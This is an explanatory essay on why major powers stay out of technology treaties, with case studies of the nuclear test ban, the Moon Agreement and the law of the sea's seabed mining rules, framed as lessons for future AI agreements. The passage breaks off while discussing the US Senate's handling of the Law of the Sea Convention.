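# Why major powers refuse technology treaties, and what that means for AI agreements

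## How states join treaties and where the process stops

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Since the mid-twentieth century, governments have used treaties to restrict particular technologies, including nuclear explosions, chemical and biological weapons, landmines, deep-sea mining and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Nearly all countries, including the most powerful, joined certain of these treaties. Most of the world joined the others, but the few states with the largest arsenals or industries stayed out. An agreement on artificial intelligence faces the same risk, because a handful of states host most of the leading developers.

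The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. By September 2026, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, but it is still not in force. A treaty can have this much support and still bind no country because states join in steps and can stop at any of them.

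### From negotiation to entry into force

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980) sets out the general rules for making treaties. Governments adopted it in 1969, and it took effect in 1980.

States first negotiate the treaty, and a major power can stop the process at this stage by withdrawing from the talks. Sometimes public opinion at home ends the negotiations. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) gives the example of US-Iran talks on trading arms for hostages. Both governments seem to have wanted the deal, but the talks collapsed as soon as the public learned of them.

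If the negotiators produce a text, the next step is adoption, which fixes the wording. At an international conference, the Vienna Convention's default is adoption by two thirds of the states present and voting. UN bodies can also adopt a text by resolution, as the General Assembly did with the test ban. *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the vote as 158 to 3, with five abstentions. India voted against the text, but that did not stop the other states from going ahead. Voting in favour did not bind a state to the treaty.

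Signature is a government's formal statement that it intends to join a treaty. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed the test ban. Signing has a small legal effect. The United Nations *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that a signatory must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. That duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party, so a government can sign and later reverse that decision. President Trump did this in April 2019 with the Arms Trade Treaty, a 2013 agreement on weapons sales that the United States had signed but never ratified. *Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, calls this "unsigning".

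A state binds itself to a treaty by ratifying it. The gap between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty requires. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the day it opened, 24 September 1996, and neither has ratified it. A state that objects only to particular provisions can ratify with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes how those provisions apply to it, unless the treaty forbids reservations or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose.

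The last step is entry into force, when the treaty becomes binding on its parties. Each treaty sets its own conditions for this. Many require a fixed number of ratifications, so the treaty can take effect without the major powers, even if it was mainly meant for them. The test ban instead requires ratification by 44 named states, which the Arms Control Association describes as the five declared nuclear powers, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and 35 others with nuclear power or research reactors. Naming the essential states ensures that the treaty can't take effect without them, but it also lets any one of them block the treaty for everyone.

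States can also reverse a ratification. Russia ratified the test ban in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. Once a treaty is in force, a party normally leaves under the treaty's own withdrawal clause. If the treaty has no such clause, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the departing party must give at least twelve months' notice.

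### The Senate's two-thirds rule

In the United States, the hardest step is usually ratification. The Constitution lets the president make treaties "provided two thirds of the Senators present concur". That threshold had a precedent in the rule before 1787, when a treaty took effect only after nine of the thirteen states had approved it, according to the U.S. Senate's *Advice and Consent*.

The president ratifies treaties, although people often say the Senate does. The Senate votes on a resolution of ratification, which gives the president permission to ratify. The resolution needs the support of two thirds of the senators present and voting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026).

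That amounts to at least two votes in favour for every vote against. If all 100 senators vote, 67 must agree, so a blocking minority is 34. That number falls with attendance, to 31 when 90 senators vote and 18 when only the bare quorum of 51 do. Since every state has two senators, the senators of 17 states can block a treaty on a full vote. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so no treaty since then has been able to pass a full Senate on one party's votes.

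Even so, the Senate rarely votes a treaty down. The Council on Foreign Relations counts 22 treaties defeated on the Senate floor in US history, including the test ban in 1999. The best-known defeat is that of the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, many senators feared that joining the League of Nations would weaken US sovereignty, and the Senate rejected the treaty after months of debate and failed amendments. *Panama Canal Treaty*, from the National Archives, counted 1,523 treaties approved and 21 rejected as of 1999, a rejection rate of about 1.4 percent.

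That rate says little about how hard the process is, because it leaves out every treaty that never came to a vote. There are several ways for that to happen:

- The president may not send the treaty over. A president who expects a hostile Senate may prefer to let a treaty die rather than suffer a defeat, as the reference entry *Treaty Power* observes.
- The Foreign Relations Committee may sit on it. Its chair decides whether and when to hold hearings, according to *An Empirical Look at U.S. Treaty Practice* (2014), and the committee is free to do nothing.
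- Time may run out. If the committee reports a treaty and the two-year Congress ends before the full Senate finishes with it, the treaty goes back to the committee, which must report it again.

Unlike a bill, a treaty does not lapse when a Congress ends, so it can wait in the Senate for decades. Hathaway (2008), writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, noted that the Senate began hearings on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in the autumn of 2007, although the treaty had been before it since 1994. The Senate occasionally sends old treaties back to the executive branch. It returned numerous treaties in 1947 and 1952, some dating from as early as 1910, according to a manual of Senate precedents from the GPO, the federal government's publisher.

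So the 34 senators needed to block a treaty rarely have to vote against it. The treaty stalls if the president and the committee chair believe that 34 senators would oppose it.

### Ratification in China and Russia

China's 1990 treaty procedure law, *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法*, sets out how the country ratifies treaties. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which publishes the law, submits a signed treaty to the State Council, the central government. The State Council examines it and refers it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body. The Standing Committee decides whether to ratify, and the president ratifies in accordance with that decision. Withdrawal follows the same steps.

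Chinese regulations in force since January 2023 require officials to report treaties that touch vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before China concludes them, as Xinhua reported in *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). The party therefore probably decides on important treaties well before the Standing Committee meets, and outsiders do not see those decisions being made.

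A Chinese refusal can therefore look like a delay. In March 1999 President Jiang Zemin promised to submit the test ban treaty to the legislature "very soon", according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group. That October, two weeks after the Senate's vote, a senior Chinese negotiator insisted that ratification was only a matter of time, The Independent reported. In 2003 a Chinese ambassador was still promising ratification "at an early date", according to Dawn's *China assures UN of ratifying CTBT soon*. In 2010 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs promised in *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* to "continue to promote the ratification". Sixteen years later China has still not ratified the treaty, but it has never announced a refusal.

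Outsiders can only guess at the reason. An opinion article in China Daily, *US can untie the nuclear knot* (2014), blamed American behaviour, above all the Senate's refusal. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point to strategic calculation and to back-and-forth between the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. Both explanations could be true, but there is no roll call to check them against. The American vote of 1999, by contrast, left a public record of who opposed the treaty and what they said.

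Russia ratifies treaties by federal law. The State Duma, the lower house, passes the law, the Federation Council, the upper house, considers it, and the president signs it. The votes are public, but they tend to follow the president's lead. Vladimir Putin announced on 5 October 2023 that he meant to pull out of the test ban, and both chambers approved the reversal by the end of the month. Observers can learn from such a vote what the Kremlin has decided, but not much about who argued for it.

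### Agreements that avoid ratification

A US president can bypass the Senate by concluding an executive agreement, which is an international agreement made without the Senate's two-thirds vote. According to the National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records*, an agreement is not a treaty in the American sense if the president does not submit it to the Senate for its advice and consent. The Vienna Convention defines a treaty more broadly, as any written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its name. An executive agreement can therefore bind the United States under international law as firmly as a treaty the Senate approved.

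Governments can also make non-binding agreements. They often call these "declarations" to show that they are stating aims rather than taking on legal duties, but some declarations are binding. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, as the United Nations points out, while the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment is not. The AI declarations that governments issued at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 are non-binding.

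A president can enter a political agreement without the votes of 67 senators, but a successor can also leave it without them. Negotiators chose this form for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran so that it would not need the Senate, Andersson Sundén and colleagues write, and President Trump later withdrew from it.

### Putnam's two-level game

Putnam argued that negotiators bargain on two levels at once, so a state does not decide on a treaty as a single actor. They bargain with their foreign counterparts at Level I and, at Level II, with the people at home whose consent the deal needs, such as legislators, ministries, the armed forces and interest groups. Putnam uses "ratification" for any domestic decision needed to endorse or carry out the deal, with or without a formal vote, so the theory applies to China as well as the United States. A state's "win-set" is the set of all agreements that would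 win approval at home, and a deal is possible only where the states' win-sets overlap.

In a hypothetical example, states A and B are negotiating how many inspections a year each must accept on its territory. A wants more than B does. In A's 100-seat senate, 51 members would vote for any treaty with at least four inspections, and 67 would vote for any treaty with at least six. B's leaders will accept no more than eight.

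If A needs a simple majority, any number of inspections from four to eight will pass in both countries. If A needs two thirds, the range narrows to six to eight. A's stricter rule makes a deal less likely, but any deal reached is better for A. If B's generals then persuade their leaders to accept no more than five inspections, four or five would still pass under A's simple majority rule. Under the two-thirds rule, no number would pass in both countries, even if both heads of government want a treaty.

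American negotiators have used the Senate's two-thirds rule as a bargaining tool. During the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, the Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty had to be acceptable to at least 67 senators. It received 68 votes, after the Carter White House offered wavering senators public works projects and other favours. Putnam adds that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship have more trouble with this tactic, because the other side doubts that anyone at home could overrule the leader.

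Putnam also argues that the less a country would suffer without an agreement, the smaller its win-set, because the vote at home is between the treaty on offer and no treaty. He therefore expects large, self-sufficient states to join fewer agreements and to bargain harder over those they do join. He adds that when a treaty's burdens fall on a few groups, those groups will have disproportionate influence over ratification.

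The inspection example is too simple, because some of A's senators might vote against eight inspections as an intrusion at home. Putnam discusses conflicts of this kind, in which each concession gains some votes and loses others. He notes that some American critics of the Versailles treaty thought its terms punished the losers of the war too severely, while others thought the terms were too lenient. Win-sets are also difficult to use as an explanation, because they are much easier to see afterwards than beforehand. If the only evidence that a treaty lay outside a state's win-set is that the state did not ratify it, then the theory has only redescribed the refusal. Explaining the refusal requires separate evidence of what the people at Level II wanted.

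### What counts as failure

To compare these cases, we count a treaty as failed if the states whose conduct matters most stay out of it, however many others join. For example, a weapons ban with 150 parties has failed if the weapon's main producers are not among them.

A party to a treaty must perform it in good faith. If it commits a serious breach, the Vienna Convention entitles the other parties to respond, in some cases by suspending or ending the treaty. A state that never joined has committed no breach, because a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Inspections and penalties address cheating by parties. They do not directly affect a state that never joined, and they may be part of the reason it stayed out.

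Putnam makes a related distinction between voluntary defection, when a government breaks its word because doing so suits it, and involuntary defection, when it cannot deliver what it promised because ratification failed at home. Refusals to join also come in both kinds, which can be hard to tell apart because a government that has lost interest in a treaty has good reason to blame its legislature.

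A treaty that fails in this sense can still have an effect. The nuclear test ban is not in force, yet most of the world has kept to an informal ban on testing, and North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century.

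## The Moon Agreement and its clause on shared resources

The Moon Agreement of 1979 is a United Nations treaty on what states may do on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Unlike the test ban, it is in force, but it does not bind the United States, Russia or China, the only countries that have launched people into space on their own rockets. The main dispute was over mining the Moon, which was not possible in 1979 and is still not done today. The clause on mining is a future-use clause, a treaty term that forbids a use of technology that is not yet practical or leaves it to later international decision.

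### How the space committee reached a text

The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) drafted the Moon Agreement during the 1970s. The committee works by consensus, so a text goes forward only if no member blocks it. It had already produced the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which set general principles but no explicit rules on mining. *Why the Moon Agreement was Adopted Despite Major States' Opposition* (Fukushima and Akiyama, 2026) traces the demand for a further treaty to the Apollo 11 landing of 1969, after which many developing countries feared that a few advanced states would take the Moon's resources for themselves.

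In 1970 the Argentine delegate, Aldo Cocca, proposed an agreement that made the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind", meaning that no state would own them and states would share their benefits under international rules. The United States supported the proposal (Mayer, 2022, *The Moon Agreement Forty Years Later*).

The Soviet Union's 1971 draft treaty repeated much of the Outer Space Treaty, stressed scientific freedom and a ban on military installations, and left out common heritage. In 1973 the Soviet delegation objected that Soviet civil law had no concept of "heritage", so the word could have a philosophical meaning but not a legal one. India and Iran wrote common heritage into their drafts anyway. The talks stalled until informal consultations produced a compromise, based on a Brazilian proposal, that became the first paragraph of Article 11.

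The superpowers also disagreed about which celestial bodies the treaty should cover. The United States wanted rules for all of them, while the Soviet Union wanted to deal with the Moon first, and the American position prevailed. The United States also proposed in 1972 that states give the UN sixty days' notice of every mission, but the Soviet Union opposed this and the proposal failed. Under the final text, states report on a mission only after launch, and only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable".

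Fukushima and Akiyama attribute the treaty's adoption largely to new members of COPUOS, which grew from 24 states in 1959 to about 50 in 1979. Many of the newcomers were former colonies that wanted a fairer international economic order, and Fukushima and Akiyama argue that the major powers had to accept provisions that did not fully reflect their interests. But COPUOS worked by consensus, so either superpower could have blocked the treaty alone. They more likely let it pass because agreeing committed them to little. The text put off the hard decisions about mining, and a state that helped to adopt the treaty was still free not to sign it. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 5 December 1979.

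### What Article 11 requires

The provisions on resources build on one another:

1. The Moon and its natural resources are the common heritage of mankind. This principle "finds its expression in the provisions of this agreement", particularly in the article's fifth paragraph.
2. No state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Moon. The Outer Space Treaty already forbade this.
3. No state, organisation, company or person may own the surface, the subsurface or natural resources "in place". The words "in place" leave room for a company to own minerals once it has dug them up.
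4. Under the fifth paragraph, the parties undertake to set up an international regime to govern mining when mining "is about to become feasible".
5. One of the regime's main purposes is to share the benefits equitably among all the parties.

Article 11 does not specify who would license a mine, how the parties would vote or how large a share anyone would receive. Supporters and critics of the treaty predicted different rules on these points.

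### The lawyer's reading and the investor's reading

Roberts Owen, the State Department's legal adviser, testified on the treaty in July 1980. The Carter administration had not yet taken a position, so he gave the arguments on both sides, but he was firm on several points of law. According to the hearing record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Moon Treaty* (1980), he expected a conference on mining in perhaps 15 to 30 years. Until then, he said, American companies would have a legal right to mine the Moon whether or not the United States joined, so the treaty imposed no moratorium. At the conference, the parties would have to negotiate in good faith, but none would have to accept a regime it disliked.

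Some critics pointed to the UN negotiations on deep-seabed mining, where "common heritage" had come to mean a regime that they thought favoured developing countries. Owen also answered them, saying that the drafters of the Moon Agreement had tied the phrase to "the provisions of this agreement" to give it its own meaning there. Legally, the parties could design a completely different regime for the Moon.

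The best-known critic was Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lawyer and lobbyist who represented the L5 Society, a group that wanted to build a space colony out of lunar materials. The society was named after L5, a point on the Moon's orbit where the gravity of the Earth and the Moon would help hold a colony in position. Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm* quoted Ratiner as calling the treaty a "wholesale giveaway of access to vital minerals".

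Ratiner argued more carefully to the senators. He accepted that the legal definition of common heritage might be open, but said most countries already agreed on what it meant in practice, so American industry would not invest on the strength of a legal interpretation. Ratiner's own law office supplied this account of his argument, which L5 News, the society's magazine, published as *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980).

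A hypothetical mine shows how both men could be right. Suppose a company has the legal right to dig a mine that would cost $10 billion and earn $15 billion, but investors fear that a future regime will take half the earnings. If they put the chance of that at 40 percent, they expect to receive $12 billion and may invest. At 70 percent, they expect $9.75 billion, less than the mine costs, and do not invest.

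Owen reasonably replied that companies already faced great uncertainty about the law and would face it whether or not the United States joined. The Outer Space Treaty did not specify the rules for a lunar mine either. Ratiner's argument therefore depends on the claim that joining would make a costly regime more likely. Critics thought it would, because countries that wanted a seabed-style regime could cite the matching words to press for the same terms. Supporters thought the United States could shape the regime better from inside. The two sides disagreed about how a conference decades away would go, and no such conference has yet met.

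Several people proposed settling the clause's meaning in advance. Delbert Smith, of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, suggested that the Senate attach reservations to protect private industry. According to *Moon Treaty Update* (Henson, 1980), a Senate staff member warned that an international court would instead look at how other agreements had used the language. The warning was too sweeping, because the Vienna Convention allows reservations within limits and lets courts use a treaty's negotiating history to supplement their reading of the text. But a statement by one party does not automatically bind the others, and investors would have known that.

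Ratiner proposed that the United States refuse to sign until COPUOS agreed on a protocol (an additional agreement) defining common heritage in a way that protected American interests. Senator Adlai Stevenson, who chaired the hearings, asked him whether the State Department could negotiate a good definition. Ratiner answered "No," but said the Senate would be glad to learn that before it approved the treaty. Since he expected the negotiation to fail, his proposal amounted to a refusal to sign.

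Legal scholars split in much the same way. Art Dula argued in *Free Enterprise and the Proposed Moon Treaty* that the agreement would discourage companies from using space resources for profit. Carl Christol, a professor of international law at the University of Southern California, thought it served the American national interest by providing an orderly route to mining.

### The campaign of 1979 and 1980

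Opposition in Congress began before the General Assembly adopted the treaty. In September 1979 Representative John Breaux of Louisiana warned a House subcommittee that UN members had already used the common heritage principle to impose a moratorium on seabed mining. The L5 Society's magazine ran a cover story against the treaty the following month.

By March 1980, Henson reported, five members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had expressed serious reservations about the treaty: the Democrats Frank Church and Dick Stone and the Republicans Jacob Javits, S. I. Hayakawa and Richard Lugar. Church chaired the committee and could have held the treaty there, though five senators were too few to block it in a full vote. Henson also reported that no member of Congress had publicly supported it. She was a founder of the L5 Society and hardly neutral, but readers could check the names she gave.

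The treaty had opponents inside the government too. A State Department memorandum argued that the United States had "nothing to gain from signing", and critics in the department started a review by several agencies. They aimed for a decision by 30 May 1980 but missed it.

Stevenson's subcommittee, part of the Senate Commerce Committee, held its hearings on 29 and 31 July. It had authority over civil space policy but not over treaties. Owen told the senators that he did not expect the administration to decide before the next year. *L5 News* gave the society's members "all the credit" for that delay.

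Robert Frosch, the administrator of NASA, described his attitude to the treaty as "massive indifference". He testified that extracting lunar materials was technically feasible but too expensive, and he expected the treaty to have little effect on NASA's programmes. If anything, he preferred to write rules for an activity once it became feasible, because rules made earlier might fail to protect national interests that no one could yet foresee.

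If lunar mining made no economic sense in 1980, as Frosch testified, the treaty was not deterring investment. But the government also had little reason, then, to fight for the treaty against the groups that expected to bear its burdens, which is the imbalance Putnam described.

The treaty did have some defenders:

- Ronald Stowe, who chaired an American Bar Association committee on aerospace law, personally favoured signature and ratification if the United States stated its own understanding of the text.
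- Eilene Galloway, a space-law expert, suggested that the future conference could create something like Inmarsat, the organisation through which states jointly ran satellites for shipping.
- Jerry Grey, of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, had warned in January that refusing to sign would make it harder for the United States to conclude cooperative agreements in space.

Ronald Reagan won the presidential election that November. A State Department lawyer told the magazine *Industrial Research & Development* that the review committee never submitted its report. Reagan administration officials called the treaty a "dead issue" in the same article, which the society reprinted in L5 News as *UN Moon Treaty Falling to US Opposition Groups* (1982). The United States has never signed the treaty.

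### How much the L5 Society caused

The evidence partly supports the story that a small society of space enthusiasts defeated a UN treaty. The society had about 4,000 members, according to Time's *Lunar Dustup*, and it lobbied the Senate and the White House. *Industrial Research & Development* reported that the Carter administration had favoured the treaty but put it on hold because of private opposition and growing wariness on the Foreign Relations Committee.

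The society had much richer allies, however. The same article named United Technologies, a large aerospace company, and the Aerospace Industries Association among the treaty's opponents, and the hearing record includes a letter from each. Alexander Haig signed United Technologies' letter in June 1980, seven months before he became Reagan's first Secretary of State. Marne Dubs, a vice president of Kennecott's development company, testified for the American Mining Congress. Drawing on the experience of ocean mining companies, he argued that the treaty could hold back private investment in space. Mining companies had an immediate reason to resist the common heritage principle because they wanted to mine the seabed.

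If Carter had signed the treaty in early 1980, he would still have needed the support of two thirds of the Senate, and the chairman of the responsible committee already had doubts. A year later the treaty would have passed to Reagan, who opposed it and objected to similar provisions on seabed mining. The L5 Society's campaign probably helped delay a decision until after the election, but there is little evidence that the United States would have become a party without the campaign.

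The Soviet Union also stayed out, which is harder to explain by lobbying because it had no private space companies and no L5 Society. Its delegates had objected to common heritage in the early 1970s, before the L5 Society existed. Outsiders cannot see how Soviet leaders weighed the final text, and those leaders may have seen no reason to bind themselves once the Americans hesitated. Still, the two states shared the ability to reach the Moon despite their opposite economic systems. Each could go on exploring under the Outer Space Treaty, so neither lost much by refusing a new agreement.

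### The Outer Space Treaty as a comparison

Both superpowers had readily joined the Outer Space Treaty. The General Assembly approved it unanimously in 1966, and the US Senate supported it by 88 votes to 0. The treaty bars states from claiming territory on the Moon and describes the exploration and use of space as "the province of all mankind". Since both superpowers had already accepted the ban on territorial claims, that ban cannot explain why they refused the Moon Agreement.

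Fukushima and Akiyama point to the Outer Space Treaty's looser wording, which imposed fewer rigid obligations. That probably helped persuade the major powers to join, but they also joined the three space treaties adopted between it and the Moon Agreement, and those contain specific rules. The totals below come from COPUOS's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025).

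| Treaty | Main subject | Parties, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | General principles, including no national claims to territory | 116 |
| Rescue Agreement (1968) | Help for astronauts in distress and their return | 100 |
| Liability Convention (1972) | Compensation for damage by space objects | 100 |
| Registration Convention (1975) | Registers of objects launched into space | 76 |
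| Moon Agreement (1979) | Activities on celestial bodies and a future regime for resources | 17 |

The United States, Russia and China belong to the four UN space treaties that preceded the Moon Agreement. The Liability Convention is the most telling of these because it requires a state that launches a space object to pay for damage the object does on the ground, even if the state was not at fault. The major powers accepted that duty even though it could prove expensive, so detailed rules and potential costs were not enough to keep them out.

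The Liability Convention sets out what a government will owe and in what circumstances. Article 11 of the Moon Agreement instead committed governments to negotiate a regime whose terms no one knew, for an industry that did not exist, with sharing as a declared aim. A state with no space programme gave up nothing by making that promise, but one that might someday mine the Moon could not tell how much it was giving up.

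The Outer Space Treaty and the Moon Agreement differed in more than the future-use clause. The Outer Space Treaty also kept nuclear weapons out of orbit, which gave both superpowers a security reason to join. By 1979 COPUOS had twice as many members, and the seabed talks had made Washington suspicious of the phrase "common heritage." The record is consistent with the clause driving the major powers away, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the politics around it.

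### The parties today and the Artemis Accords

The agreement needed only five ratifications to enter into force, and it took effect in July 1984 after Uruguay, Chile, the Philippines, the Netherlands and Austria ratified it. Few others followed, even among the countries it was meant to help. The official list of members, the United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*, does not include Argentina, which proposed common heritage, or Brazil, which supplied the compromise. India, which landed a spacecraft on the Moon in 2023, argued for the principle in the negotiations and signed in 1982 but has never ratified.

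These absences complicate the idea that rich states alone defeated the treaty. One explanation is that other states had little to gain once the spacefaring states stayed out, because there would be no benefits to share. According to Henson, Venezuela indicated in 1980 that it would not sign unless the United States signed first. Venezuela joined only in 2016.

Saudi Arabia gave notice of withdrawal on 5 January 2023 and left a year later, which brought the number of parties to 17. Some sources still give 18, including NTI's *Moon Agreement*, a reference page that the American security organisation stopped updating in April 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* lists a ratification by Colombia in March 2024 that does not appear on the UN list. The entry is probably a mistake, and someone may have filed Colombia's ratification under the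 wrong treaty. It comes with a Colombian declaration about satellite orbits, and a UK government treaty record shows France objecting in January 2025 to Colombia's interpretation of the Outer Space Treaty.

Six months before it gave notice that it would leave the Moon Agreement, Saudi Arabia signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon that the United States and seven other countries launched in 2020. The timing suggests a connection, but signing the Accords does not oblige a state to leave the Agreement. Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty* points out that Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands belong to both. The Philippines joined them in 2025.

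NASA describes the Accords as building on the Outer Space Treaty. Signatories affirm that extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory, which the treaty forbids. Unlike parties to the Moon Agreement, they do not promise to create an international regime that shares the benefits. The Accords are non-binding, so they did not need the Senate's approval. Any country may sign, with or without a space programme, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026).

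Argentina, Brazil and India have all signed the Artemis Accords. NASA (2026) announced that Vietnam became the 78th signatory on 28 October 2026. Grey's warning that a refusal would leave the United States short of partners has not come true. But neither China nor Russia has signed, and the two are planning their own lunar base.

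## The law of the sea and the rewritten seabed mining rules

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea sets rules for most uses of the ocean, including navigation, fishing and drilling. Part XI covers mining on the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. The United States and several other industrial states rejected Part XI, and governments rewrote it in 1994. Most of those states then joined the Convention, but the United States still has not. Governments never rewrote the Moon Agreement, so this case is a better test of whether holdouts will join a treaty once the clause they object to is changed.

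### What Part XI required of miners

Mining companies were interested in polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps on the deep ocean floor that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Part XI declared the seabed's minerals the common heritage of mankind, as the Moon Agreement did for the Moon's. But Part XI also set out a detailed mining regime, which the Moon Agreement left for later.

A miner needed a contract with a new organisation, the International Seabed Authority, in whose Assembly each party had one vote. The Authority would have its own mining company, called the Enterprise. Each applicant had to find an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority would keep one part for the Enterprise or for developing countries.

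Part XI also limited production, to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. For roughly the first 20 years of mining, the ceiling on seabed nickel equalled the growth in annual world nickel consumption over the five years before mining began, plus 60 percent of the growth after that. If annual consumption grew by 100,000 tonnes in those five years and by another 100,000 tonnes afterwards, the world's seabed mines could together produce 160,000 tonnes a year. The first 38,000 tonnes were reserved for the Enterprise.

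The Enterprise would also need equipment that only a few Western companies knew how to build. If it could not buy suitable technology on the open market, contractors had to sell it theirs on "fair and reasonable" commercial terms.

Contractors owed the Authority $1 million a year even before they mined anything. Once production started, they could choose between two payment schemes. Under the simpler one, a company paid 5 percent of the market value of its metals for the first ten years and 12 percent after that. A mine producing $1 billion of metal a year would have owed $50 million a year at first and $120 million later.

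These terms could also change. Fifteen years after mining began, the parties would hold a conference to review the system. If they failed to agree within five years, three quarters of them could adopt and ratify amendments that would bind all the others.

### The American refusal in 1982

The negotiating conference adopted the Convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it. France, Canada and Japan voted in favour, while most of industrial Western Europe and the Eastern bloc abstained, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Law of the Sea Treaty* (1982), a critique from a conservative American think tank.

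President Reagan announced on 9 July that the United States would not sign. In his statement (Reagan Library, 1982), he objected to the forced transfer of private technology, the Authority's decision-making process and the possibility of amendments without American consent. He also complained that future miners had no assured access to the seabed and that national liberation movements might share in the proceeds. He did not mention the production ceiling or the payments by name, but his more general complaint about provisions that would "deter future development" probably covers them.

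Reagan conceded that the market did not yet justify seabed mining and that nobody knew when it would. As with the Moon, the government was refusing rules for an industry that did not exist. Unlike the Moon Agreement, the Convention also contained much that the United States wanted. Reagan called the parts on navigation and overflight consistent with American interests. In March 1983 he announced that the United States would follow most of the provisions unrelated to seabed mining as customary international law, the unwritten rules that states come to accept as binding. He also claimed an exclusive economic zone, in which a coastal state controls fishing and drilling out to 200 nautical miles.

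### What the 1994 Agreement changed

By November 1993 the Convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect a year later. Almost all came from developing countries, and Iceland was the only Western industrial state that had ratified. The Authority was about to open without the countries that had the money and technology for seabed mining.

Governments began informal talks on revising Part XI in 1990, and the United Nations General Assembly adopted the *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* in July 1994. The resolution's stated goal was universal participation in the Convention. Legally, the Agreement and Part XI form a single instrument, and the Agreement prevails where they conflict, as the Centre for International Law, a research institute in Singapore, notes.

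| Subject | Reagan's complaint in 1982 | What the 1994 Agreement did |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Companies would have to transfer it | Dropped the duty and kept a general promise of cooperation |
| Production | None specific | Dropped the ceiling and applied commercial principles and world trade rules |
| Decisions | The United States lacked a fair role | Reserved a seat for the United States on the Authority's Council and let small groups of states with major interests block decisions |
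| Amendments | They could bind the United States without its approval | Dropped the three-quarters procedure, so that changes to Part XI need consensus in the Council |
| Access | Future miners had no guarantee of it | Made it hard for the Council to reject an application that its technical experts recommend |
| Payments | None specific | Dropped the fixed scale and required rates similar to those for mining on land |
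| The Enterprise | None specific | Ended the duty of states to finance its first mine and required it to begin with joint ventures |
| Liberation movements | They might share in the proceeds | Gave the largest contributors seats on a finance committee that decides by consensus |

The Council is the Authority's 36-member executive body. The Agreement reserves a seat on it for the United States, if it wants one, but identifies it only as the state that had the largest economy when the Convention took effect. The new voting rules also create several groups of four states, such as the largest consumers of the metals and the largest investors in seabed mining. Any three members of one of these groups can block a decision, so the United States would need only two allies in its group.

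But the Agreement did not abolish the system. Miners still need the Authority's approval and must offer it half of each site, and the minerals remain the common heritage of mankind. A state that joins the Convention now accepts Part XI as the Agreement modified it. UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had*, a page that supports ratification, wrongly claims that the United States could join without being bound by Part XI.

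### Which states joined

The following industrial states became parties to the Convention after the revision:

- 1994: Australia and Germany
- 1995: Austria, Greece and Italy
- 1996: Finland, France, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea and Sweden
- 1997: Portugal, Russia, Spain and the United Kingdom
- 1998: Belgium and Poland
- Later: Canada (2003), Denmark (2004) and Switzerland (2009)

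China also ratified in 1996. The timing is good evidence that the revision mattered. Germany and the United Kingdom had refused to sign the original Convention because of Part XI, and both joined within three years of the Agreement. France and Japan had voted for the Convention in 1982 and signed it, but waited for the revision before ratifying.

Other things also changed in those years. The Convention was about to take effect whether or not the industrial states joined, and a state outside it would have no say in how the Authority began its work. The Cold War had ended, and developing countries had become more willing to accept market rules. Seabed mining also looked further off than it had in the 1970s, so less was at stake. The revision probably removed the main obstacle for most of these governments, but it might not have succeeded in 1984. It was also not always enough, since Canada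 waited another nine years to join, largely because of fishing disputes.

### Why the Senate has not approved the Convention

The revision also won the support of the American executive branch. The United States signed the Agreement in July 1994, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate with the Convention that October. Republicans won control of the Senate a month later, and Jesse Helms became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. He opposed the Convention and did not hold hearings on it.

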